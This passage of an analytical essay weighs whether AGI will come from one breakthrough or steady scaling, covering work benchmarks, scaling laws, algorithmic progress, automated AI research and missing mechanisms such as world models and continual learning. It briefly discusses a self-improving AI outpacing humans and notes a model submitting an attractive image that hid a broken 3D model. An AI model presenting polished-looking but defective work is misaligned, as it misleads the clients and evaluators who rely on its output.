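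Some of that rise came from giving the agents more resources. At launch, an agent could spend up to $30 on computing per project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize its drafts. These resources make sense for finding out what AI can do, but they make the results from the two dates harder to compare. They can also raise the cost. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each success would have cost $150 ÷ 0.158, or about $950, compared with an average professional's fee of $633. The actual cost was presumably lower, because the center set the limit so that most projects would finish without reaching it. But a client would also have to sort the good work from the bad.

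That is difficult. The center built an AI judge, tuned it on older AI models and tried it on newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was a misshapen block. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this. The result supports the idea that paid work needs demanding judges, although the human evaluators are estimating what a client would accept and aren't spending their own money.

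The index leaves out a lot of work, including anything physical, anything that requires talking to the client, and projects whose results take months to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole professions. They have a point, because writing a clear brief and gathering the files is a difficult part of the job, and somebody has already done it before the task begins.

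Epoch AI, the research organization Brand and Burnham work with, later tried the experiment on itself. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how it gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, earned 65% of the available marks on average. That falls short of automating two-thirds of the jobs, because employees are expected to finish their assignments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a later round that included newer models, in which none of the six tested met Epoch's standard for an employee.

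None of those newer models is on the Remote Labor Index leaderboard of July 2026, so 15.8% may well understate what the best systems can now do. Work tests may also be losing some of their advantage. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, when it launched the model that November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Once a score helps sell a product, developers have the same reason to train for the test as they had with ARC.

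### Demand and delay

Sales figures avoid that problem, because nobody can train a model to have paying customers without making something people want. But they measure demand, which can come from a narrow range of uses, as it did for pocket calculators, which sold in huge numbers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that AI's impact is very uneven across the economy and will become more so, and that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. They deliberately left industries such as government and real estate out of their benchmark, which concentrates on 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and finance. An AI company could become extraordinarily profitable by serving those fields even if its models were of little use for most other jobs.

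A defender of the economic view can reply that the breadth of sales matters more than the total. If one system sold well in nearly every occupation, and customers kept paying for it to do whole jobs, the system would be hard to call narrow. That seems right to skeptics of revenue targets as well, and it returns to Nilsson's measure, the fraction of jobs that machines can do.

Popularity alone can't establish a breakthrough. ChatGPT had reached about a tenth of the world's population by July 2025, and Claude had about 12.5 million monthly users in February 2026, nearly 50% more than a month earlier. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, failed almost 96% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. People evidently find an AI useful long before it can finish a commissioned project, because they can ask it for a paragraph or a formula and do the rest themselves. OpenAI's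 *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI did part of this research itself, but the findings hardly suggest that AI has replaced freelancers.

Adoption can also lag behind capability. Factories took decades to reorganize around the electric motor, and a law firm that wants to use AI has to consider liability, confidential files and what work to give its junior staff. An AGI could exist for years before it had a visible effect on profits. This is a serious objection to a revenue threshold, but a much weaker one to the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems the work directly. If slow adoption fully explained AI's limited economic effect, the systems should do well on that index, but so far they mostly haven't. Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap also exists because benchmarks favor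 tasks that are easy to grade.

### ChatGPT and the money that followed

ChatGPT is the obvious candidate for what Goertzel calls an AGI Sputnik moment, a demonstration that makes near-term AGI evident to the public and policy makers. It clearly reached both audiences. Unlike Sputnik, it was something people could try for themselves. Governments also reacted quickly. Within a year of its release, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI and the British government had held an international summit on AI safety. It is less clear that ChatGPT showed AGI was near, and Goertzel himself wasn't persuaded.

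The phrase came back in January 2025 with a different meaning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a reasoning model called R1 that performed about as well as leading American ones, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". He was talking about national rivalry, because Americans had discovered that a competitor was closer than they thought. R1 could have that effect without making AGI look more feasible. Investors even reacted at first by selling, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day as they wondered whether AI companies would need so many of its chips.

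After ChatGPT, by contrast, investment rose sharply. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out, it announced a much larger investment, reportedly of $10 billion. By October 2025 it had put in more than $13 billion, according to Fortune, and held a stake of about 27% worth some $135 billion, which implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. OpenAI had also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. These figures shouldn't be added together, because they measure cash invested, the paper value of a stake and a promise to spend, but each is huge compared with the funding AGI researchers used to have.

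Goertzel correctly predicted that funding would put the computer-science approach to AGI ahead of brain simulation. But most of it went to LLMs rather than his own OpenCog, which combines logical reasoning, evolutionary search and neural networks around a shared store of knowledge. He had said in 2020 that rival approaches were the well-funded ones, so ChatGPT added to an existing funding lead.

Investors had seen an LLM hold a conversation and wanted more of the same. Large technology companies could also add LLMs to products they already sold, and rent out the computers to run them. But the most important reason for funding LLMs was probably that an LLM company could tell investors how it would spend another billion dollars. It would buy more chips and train a larger model, which past results suggested would be better. OpenCog's researchers still had to figure out how to make its parts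 work together, and nobody could say how much that would cost or whether money would help.

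## The view that no single breakthrough is needed

Many people who build LLMs expect developers to reach AGI by scaling present methods and improving them a little with each release, without having to wait for a discovery. They doubt that anyone will be able to pick out one test, product or idea as the decisive breakthrough.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a typical version of this view in 2026. According to R&D World, he said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He expects AI to be "jagged" even then, superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, but he expects its weakest performance to rise until it can do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. The change can still feel abrupt to users. One of Brockman's engineers couldn't get an earlier version of the AI to do low-level systems engineering, but he could give a newer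 version a design document and get back the working program he wanted.

If AGI arrives without a single breakthrough, people will only be able to date it afterwards. Economists have the same problem with recessions, because they need many months of figures to tell a recession from a brief downturn. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. A historian in 2040 might likewise date AGI to a model that reviewers did not consider a major advance when it was released.

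This makes the view hard to refute, since a supporter can always say that AGI hasn't arrived yet. But it implies that more computing power and ordinary improvements will keep producing gains, a prediction people can check.

### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling law

The best-known historical argument for scaling is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have beaten the alternatives "by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling price of computing. During a single project, researchers have a roughly fixed amount of computing, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people already know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, much more computing becomes available, and a general method that can use it overtakes the hand-built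 one. In chess, one of his examples, many researchers had tried to give programs a humanlike understanding of the game, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by searching through an enormous number of positions.

The lesson is bitter for researchers because it makes their expertise look like a distraction. But it is an incomplete argument that AGI needs no breakthrough. Even if general methods are better than specialized ones, somebody has to invent them, and it doesn't follow that anyone already has the right one. Sutton has since praised Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, for arguing their limitations "again and again". R&D World calls this a reversal, but it may not be one, because a person can believe in general methods and still think that predicting human text is the wrong thing to scale.

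In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, put numbers on the idea in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts the next word. To calculate it, researchers take the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over the whole text. A model that always predicted the right word with complete certainty would have a loss of zero. Kaplan and colleagues found that, if developers enlarge the network and its training data to match, loss falls with computing power along a power law:

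loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by about 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

These returns are very poor, but they are predictable, which can matter more to an investor. A company could train a few small models, extend the trend line and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it. Marcus objects that people treat scaling laws as properties of the universe when they are only "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", which eventually ran out. He is right that the laws are empirical. The simple formula must fail at some point, because it lets the loss fall toward zero, and no amount of computing can make human language perfectly predictable.

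A more immediate problem is that loss doesn't measure the useful work customers pay for. If a model's loss falls by 11%, from 3 to 2.67, the probability it typically gives to the right next word rises from about 5% to about 7%. Nobody could tell from this whether the model can now prepare a tax return, because loss is an average over all sorts of text. A model can lower it by getting better at algebra, but also by learning more surnames and football scores.

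Many useful tasks also have a long series of steps, all of which must go right. If a task has 20 independent steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task about 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 97% per step it succeeds 54% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Smooth improvement on each step can therefore turn a model that is useless to a customer into a useful one. But if the model can't do one of the 20 steps at all, it will fail the task every time, however good it becomes at the other 19. Researchers who think today's systems lack an essential mechanism, such as continual learning, believe AI is in roughly this position.

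### Large steps or small ones

If technologies usually improve in small steps, people who expect one decisive breakthrough in AI need a special reason to expect it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a machine's performance stood at 600 units and had been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later a new design reached 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took 5, so the jump is 95 years.

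The researchers found ten events that each clearly moved a trend forward by more than a century of progress at its previous rate. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead in the speed of a short message. But only 12 of the 38 trends contained a jump this large and clear, even though the researchers had chosen trends that looked likely to have one. On average, these jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in a trend. Large jumps do happen, but someone who knew nothing else about a technology shouldn't expect one.

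The two AI trends were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the winning error rate in an annual image-recognition contest. Neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. The contest's winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, then to 16.4% in 2012, when a neural network named AlexNet won. At the earlier pace of 2.4 percentage points a year, the 2012 drop was about four years' progress in one. Yet AlexNet persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks, and it was one of the most important events in the history of AI. A ten-year threshold, with the pace set by two years of earlier results, is much too crude to identify breakthroughs in a field that moves this fast.

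Steady progress can also produce a jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. Planes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the transatlantic speed record until a plane could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. By then planes were much faster than ships. AI could change employment in an occupation just as suddenly. If a system improves at every part of bookkeeping but still can't finish the accounts without help, firms will keep their bookkeepers. When it can, it will probably also be much faster and cheaper than they are. Someone who looked only at employment figures would think there had been a breakthrough, but they could have seen the change coming by tracking how much of the work the system could do without help.

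A jump also doesn't have to be important. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which put it centuries ahead of a conventional trend line. It lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Penicillin was important, but it didn't cause a jump of even ten years in the trend of American deaths from syphilis.

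AI Impacts' trends stop before the rise of LLMs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gains in language models had come from. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had cut the computing needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, swapped individual components for older ones and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, which leaves a factor of more than 2,200 unexplained.

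Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by comparing whole designs at different sizes. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the usual word-by-word network before the transformer. It needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The researchers estimate that the advantage of early transformers over LSTMs was about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets.

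The next largest gain came from correcting a mistake. Kaplan's scaling-law paper had advised developers who got more computing to use relatively little of it for additional training text. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that the network and the text should grow equally. By 2023, this correction contributed another factor of 3.7, and all the smaller improvements together contributed about 2.6. The published total, which multiplies the three factors before rounding, is 3,360. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, or 88% together with the correction.

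The 72% figure supports the view that decisive discoveries matter. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more uneven than smooth trend lines suggest, and that future progress may depend on new architectures. But the same experiments also support scaling, because the transformer's advantage was about 8-fold in small models and grew with model size. A developer who had the idea in 2017 and never enlarged the network would have gained rather little from it. This also makes important ideas hard to recognize early. An idea may look modest or even harmful in small experiments until someone pays to try it at full size, so it may be possible to date even a decisive discovery only in retrospect.

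However, the 352 is an extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by 2023 standards, and a slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the figure a lot. The total is also about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better training data may account for some of the difference, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

This argument predates LLMs. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might be enough for a small project to build an AI able to improve itself. Such an AI might go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or less, putting the project far ahead of everyone else. He pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same basic design, yet only humans worked out how to reach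 the Moon. Hanson thought intelligence depended on a great many separate tools and pieces of knowledge. Many groups would discover these gradually and copy them from one another, so no single project would get very far ahead.

Yudkowsky and Hanson have each been partly right. One fairly simple design did replace a large number of specialized ones, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But this took some of the largest budgets in the industry, and competitors quickly copied the advances. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was the best model for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. So far, Hanson looks closer to the truth about whether one group will pull far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky's prediction was about AI that improves itself, though, and no such AI existed to observe in 2008.

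### Reading one graph in two ways

Epoch AI measures those leads with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the numbers that best fit the actual scores. This lets it compare models that never took the same tests. The best score at any time has risen as follows:

| Period | Rise in best score | Pace per year |
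|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | about 4 points | about 3 points |
| June to September 2024 | about 6 points | about 24 points |
| Since September 2024 | steady rise | about 14 or 15 points |

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length. People who believe in discoveries think this explains the table. For fifteen months after GPT-4, developers made slow progress. Then a new idea produced a jump, followed by a much faster pace. They can also use a comparison by Epoch AI, which found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, but by only 6 a year among models that don't reason in this way. Over two years, this would make a difference of 16 points. (Developers were presumably putting most of their effort into reasoning models by then, so the older kind might have done better with more attention.)

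Believers in steady progress see the move to reasoning models as much less dramatic. OpenAI built o1-preview on the same kind of LLM as before and trained it with reinforcement learning, a decades-old technique. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in computing for initial training. That is a large gain, but computing budgets for notable models were growing about 4.1-fold a year, fast enough to increase tenfold in about twenty months. The best score has also risen in a nearly straight line since o1-preview, including in the summer of 2025, when GPT-5 came out and Marcus thought it "just okay".

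AI Impacts' method gives a rough size for the jump. At the pace of the preceding fifteen months, a 6-point gain would have taken nearly two years, so o1-preview was a little over a year and a half early. But Epoch AI, using data that go back to December 2021, estimates that the pace before April 2024 was about 8 points a year, which would make the model only about six months early. The result depends heavily on the starting point, and there is no obviously correct one, because Epoch warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

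The table also makes the timing look more exact than it is. Epoch AI found that the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and claims only that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI looked for a single date on which the pace changed, and it acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual. The spacing of the index's points also depends on the statistical model behind it, so 6 points in 2024 may not represent the same amount of ability as 6 points in 2026.

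Reasoning was probably a real but moderate discovery, since it made further progress possible but didn't bring AI most of the way to AGI. Several more discoveries like it, spaced a year or two apart, would look like a smooth trend over a long enough period. That would support a weaker version of the view, in which AI keeps needing new ideas but no particular idea has to be decisive.

### The automated AI researcher

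Many people who expect steady progress now treat the automated AI researcher as a decisive milestone. This is an AI system that can carry out AI research projects with little or no human help. Treating it as decisive largely fits their view that no single breakthrough is needed, because they expect to reach it gradually. Once such a system exists, it would also matter less if today's models lack something important, because AI could help look for what is missing.

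The argument for treating automated AI research as decisive is that better AI would do better research, which would in turn produce better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on September 6, OpenAI says it has completed an early stage of automating AI research. It claims to have an automated "research intern", a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which according to Fortune (2026) would be able to set its own research questions.

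The two jobs still look far apart. An intern works through a list someone else wrote, and OpenAI's staff still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning. When agents completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases.

OpenAI also reports that, by mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. This ratio measures how long the agents ran, so a day spent on a hopeless idea counts as much as a day that produces something useful. OpenAI acknowledges this kind of problem and expects research as a whole to speed up less than the individual measures suggest. But all of these figures are self-reported, and OpenAI both set the goal for the intern and judged that it was met.

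*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that in the second quarter of 2026 each of its engineers added roughly eight times as many lines of code a day to the company's software as in 2024. This figure measures the amount of code rather than its value, and an AI may take 500 lines to do what a careful engineer would do in 100.

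Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, includes some evidence from outside the company. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, AI systems went from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Researchers need this skill, but reproducing a result is much easier than deciding which results would be worth having.

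Even a fully automated researcher might not set off Good's explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that new ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. They therefore look for the conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI alone is enough to make AI progress speed up, without more people or more computing. In simplified form, the condition is:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

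The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, because they estimate that each has roughly tripled every year. They put the effect of better algorithms on ability at 6.5, based on the past relationship between computing and ECI scores. The effect of ability on research productivity must then be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

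To see how close companies are, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the time of the earlier model, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 is roughly 4), well short of the 15% needed to meet the condition. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen about tenfold.

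At 9% a point, the strength of the loop is about 0.09 × 6.5, or roughly 0.6. Suppose a company hires enough people to increase its research effort by 1%. The better AI that results eventually adds the equivalent of another 0.6%, the improvement from that adds 0.36%, and so on, until the total approaches 2.5%. That is a valuable return on the new staff, but a limited one. If the strength were 1 or more, the additions would never get smaller, and the total would grow without limit.

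The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, which makes their conclusion safer. Their figure for the return to research is less certain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold growth. If that were right and research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 (ln 10 ÷ ln 3) rather than 1, the threshold would drop to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. They call their calculation very rough, and they also think the effect of each extra point has been growing. The result therefore suggests only that the threshold has probably not been reached yet.

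Limited computing could slow the feedback loop even if research speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to illustrate Gundlach's finding that some algorithms help only in large models. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the computing available for training, and suppose ability equals T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. If both are 10, ability is 100. If automated researchers then raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 10, ability is still 100. A supporter of the feedback loop can answer that researchers found this sort of algorithm because they expected more computing every year, and that they would look for a different sort if they didn't.

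Cunningham and colleagues think automated researchers may speed up work that a computer can easily check, such as making training code run faster, well before they can produce a major breakthrough. They cite an experiment, reported by Anthropic, in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Those decisions were about the next step in a project, which is a very different task from inventing the transformer.

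### Altman's bet on a new architecture

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, bet in a 2026 talk that there is "another new architecture to find", one that would improve on transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs (quoted in Marcus, *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*). He advised using AI to help look for it.

Marcus presents this as a retreat, because fourteen months earlier Altman had claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The remark is notable coming from the head of a company that has spent so much on scaling, but the title of Marcus's post goes further than the quotation. Altman bet that a much better architecture exists, and he could still believe that OpenAI could reach AGI without it. Engineers similarly kept making useful improvements to propeller planes for years after others had begun work on the jet engine.

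Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the computing budgets of 2017, switching from an LSTM to a transformer was equivalent to having about 77 times as much computing. With budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, developers need about three years to increase their computing that much. A new architecture with the same advantage would therefore save its owner about three years, and competitors without it could catch up by continuing to increase their computing, provided they didn't run out of money, chips or electricity first. But they couldn't catch up this way if the new architecture could do something that a transformer can't do at any size.

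## The view that a missing mechanism must first be discovered

Some researchers think people have an ability that today's LLMs can't acquire at any size. For them, the decisive breakthrough would be discovering how to build it, perhaps in a paper that few people outside the field read. But they disagree about what is missing. The best-known candidates are a world model, learning from experience, continual learning, learning from few examples, explicit symbols, and the ability to create new explanations.

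### Predicting what will happen

Yann LeCun, who left Meta as chief AI scientist in 2025 and founded the company AMI Labs, thinks LLMs lack an adequate world model. This is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to one's own actions. Someone carrying a full cup of coffee through a crowd uses one to predict when people might bump into them, and slows down beforehand.

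One way to build a world model is to train a network to generate the next frame of a video. LeCun thinks this wastes effort on unpredictable details that hardly matter, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. His joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a compressed description of the scene instead. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

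LeCun and his colleagues at Meta tried the idea on robots. They began with more than a million hours of internet video (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025, *V-JEPA 2*). A network called an encoder turned each small patch of a clip into a list of numbers, an embedding. The researchers hid some of the patches, and a second network, the predictor, estimated their embeddings from the visible patches. Training adjusted both networks to make the predictions more accurate.

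If the encoder turned every patch into the same list of numbers, the predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the researchers took the correct answers from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which training didn't adjust directly.

At this point the system could predict how scenes tend to unfold, but not the effects of a robot's movements. The researchers then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of its movements. Given the current picture and a possible movement, the predictor predicts the embedding of the next picture.

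The researchers gave the arm a task by supplying a photograph of the result they wanted, such as a cup in a new place. The system tried 800 possible movements in its world model, compared the predicted results with the photograph, and refined the best candidates ten times. The arm made the best movement, the camera took a new picture, and the process started again. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan.

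The researchers ran ten trials of each task in each of two laboratories that don't appear in the training video. They compared the system with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

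A comparison with Cosmos matters more for LeCun's argument, because Cosmos generates video. In one laboratory, Cosmos took four minutes to plan each movement and never picked up and placed either object, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box. But the researchers gave Cosmos only 80 candidate movements to try rather than 800, and they knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it. A team that specialized in Cosmos might well have done better.

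The figures are also noisy. An arm can't place a cup without grasping it first, yet the success rate for placing was higher than for grasping. The placing task included extra photographs of the intermediate stages, which may explain this, but a few lucky grips also make a big difference in 20 trials.

Those photographs supplied part of the plan by dividing the 18-step placing task into stretches of 4, 10 and 4 steps. With just ten possible movements at each step, the whole task would have 10^18 sequences to consider. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

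LeCun often says that a child can learn to clear the dinner table and load the dishwasher, and that no robot can. A robot that did this in an unfamiliar kitchen would be the sort of demonstration he is looking for, and V-JEPA 2 is a long way from it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence argues in its report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025) that an agent can't learn how to act just by watching video. V-JEPA 2 did need some practice with a robot arm, but 62 hours was surprisingly little.

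LLMs may not lack world models entirely. Researchers trained a small transformer on nothing but lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found they could read the pieces' positions from its internal activity. It is much less clear that a model can learn from text how a wet glass slips.

### Learning from consequences

David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton think AI should learn mainly from the results of its own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating human writing can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They want agents that act over months or years and learn from measurable results. A health assistant, for example, could suggest a new bedtime and then use data from the user's watch to check whether they slept better.

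The hard part is deciding which action deserves the credit, because rewards often come late. Sutton's best-known answer is temporal-difference learning. The system keeps a value for each situation, which is the total reward it expects from there on, and after each step it calculates an error:

error = reward + value of new situation − value of old situation

Suppose a cleaning robot goes from the kitchen to the hall and then to its charger, which is worth 1 point. Both rooms start with a value of 0. After each move, the robot corrects the value of the room it left by half the error.

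On the first trip, the move from kitchen to hall gives an error of 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, so the kitchen's value stays at 0. The move from hall to charger gives 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the hall's value rises to 0.5. On the second trip, the move into the hall gives 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the kitchen's value rises to 0.25. The robot has never received a reward for leaving the kitchen, but its learned values now favor that move. In the same way, a program can learn to value an opening move that leads to a win fifty moves later. The usual formula also gives later rewards slightly less weight than immediate ones.

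Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto described this mathematically in the 1980s. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, that was years before anyone realized that the brain's dopamine system uses the same method. This helps explain why Sutton looks to animals. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. A machine that learned its way around an unfamiliar world without copying human examples would be the kind of demonstration that suits his view.

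DeepMind's AlphaZero did this in 2017 for chess, shogi and Go, but those games have fixed rules and a clear winner. Even a simple game can be hard to start learning. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind cofounder, recalls in an interview published by McDowell (2026) that the company's early system couldn't win a single point at the video game Pong for what felt like six months. It lost every game 21–0, so the results gave it very little to learn from. Once it had won a point, it improved quickly. In most jobs the first success takes much longer to reach, and nobody will let a machine fail a thousand times at running real restaurants until it learns how.

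LLM developers have already adopted part of Sutton and Silver's program. Since 2024 they have used reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers, and it has worked very well. This success supports the claim that experience matters, but not Sutton's stronger view that LLMs are the wrong place to start. A model already trained on a lot of text is more likely to earn a first reward, and reinforcement learning can then improve it from there. But people still choose the problems and the scoring, and the learning normally stops when the company releases the model.

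### Getting better at the job

Continual learning means learning from experience after release and retaining both the new knowledge and the old. Today's models mostly can't do this. In heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis says AI has a "goldfish brain" because a model can look something up on the internet but will have forgotten it by the next session.

Developers can't leave training switched on, because new learning overwrites old learning, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network with a single adjustable number, or parameter, might do an old task best when the number is 2 and a new task best when it is 6. Training on the new task alone would move the number to 6 and ruin the old skill, while training on both would leave it at about 4, which is mediocre for each. A real network has billions of parameters, so some setting probably suits both tasks. But if the new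 data contain no examples of the old task, training doesn't favor that setting over ones that suit only the new task.

Mixing in old examples helps, and companies can afford to do this when they build a new model, but it would be a very expensive way to remember one day's events at a single customer's office.

An easier solution is external memory. The model can write notes and search them later while its parameters stay fixed. The essay *Continual Learning* argues that storing an experience isn't the same as becoming better because of it. One of its examples is a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week, but a notebook would solve that problem. External memory is much less useful for skills that nobody can put into words.

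In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel imagines teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. When it goes badly, the teacher sends the student away and writes notes on what went wrong for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody would learn to play, however good the notes became. Patel thinks people are stuck with roughly this method when they try to teach an LLM to do a job. In his view, employees are valuable largely because they pick up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practice.

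So his test is whether an AI can learn on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar occupation. An employer could check by comparing its work in the sixth month with its work in the first week.

Researchers at MIT made some progress in 2025 with SEAL, a method in which an LLM reads a passage, writes its own training examples about it and trains on them. The model could then answer more questions about the passage without seeing it again, but it got worse at questions about earlier passages as it took in new ones. GPT-5 also scored zero on long-term memory storage in the ten-ability test.

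### Learning from less

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, helped build AlexNet and understands the value of large neural networks. He now thinks that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that AI is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer).

Sutskever's main reason is that models generalize much worse than people. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thinks today's models resemble the first student, but with even more practice.

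Driving gives an idea of the gap. One teenager needed about 50 hours of supervised practice to get a license, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours comes to 1,500 miles, so Waymo has had over 130,000 times as much practice. This comparison exaggerates the teenager's advantage, since a teenager has already spent years learning to see and move, and Waymo kept collecting miles long after its cars could drive. Sutskever answers that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and that evolution can't have prepared them for those.

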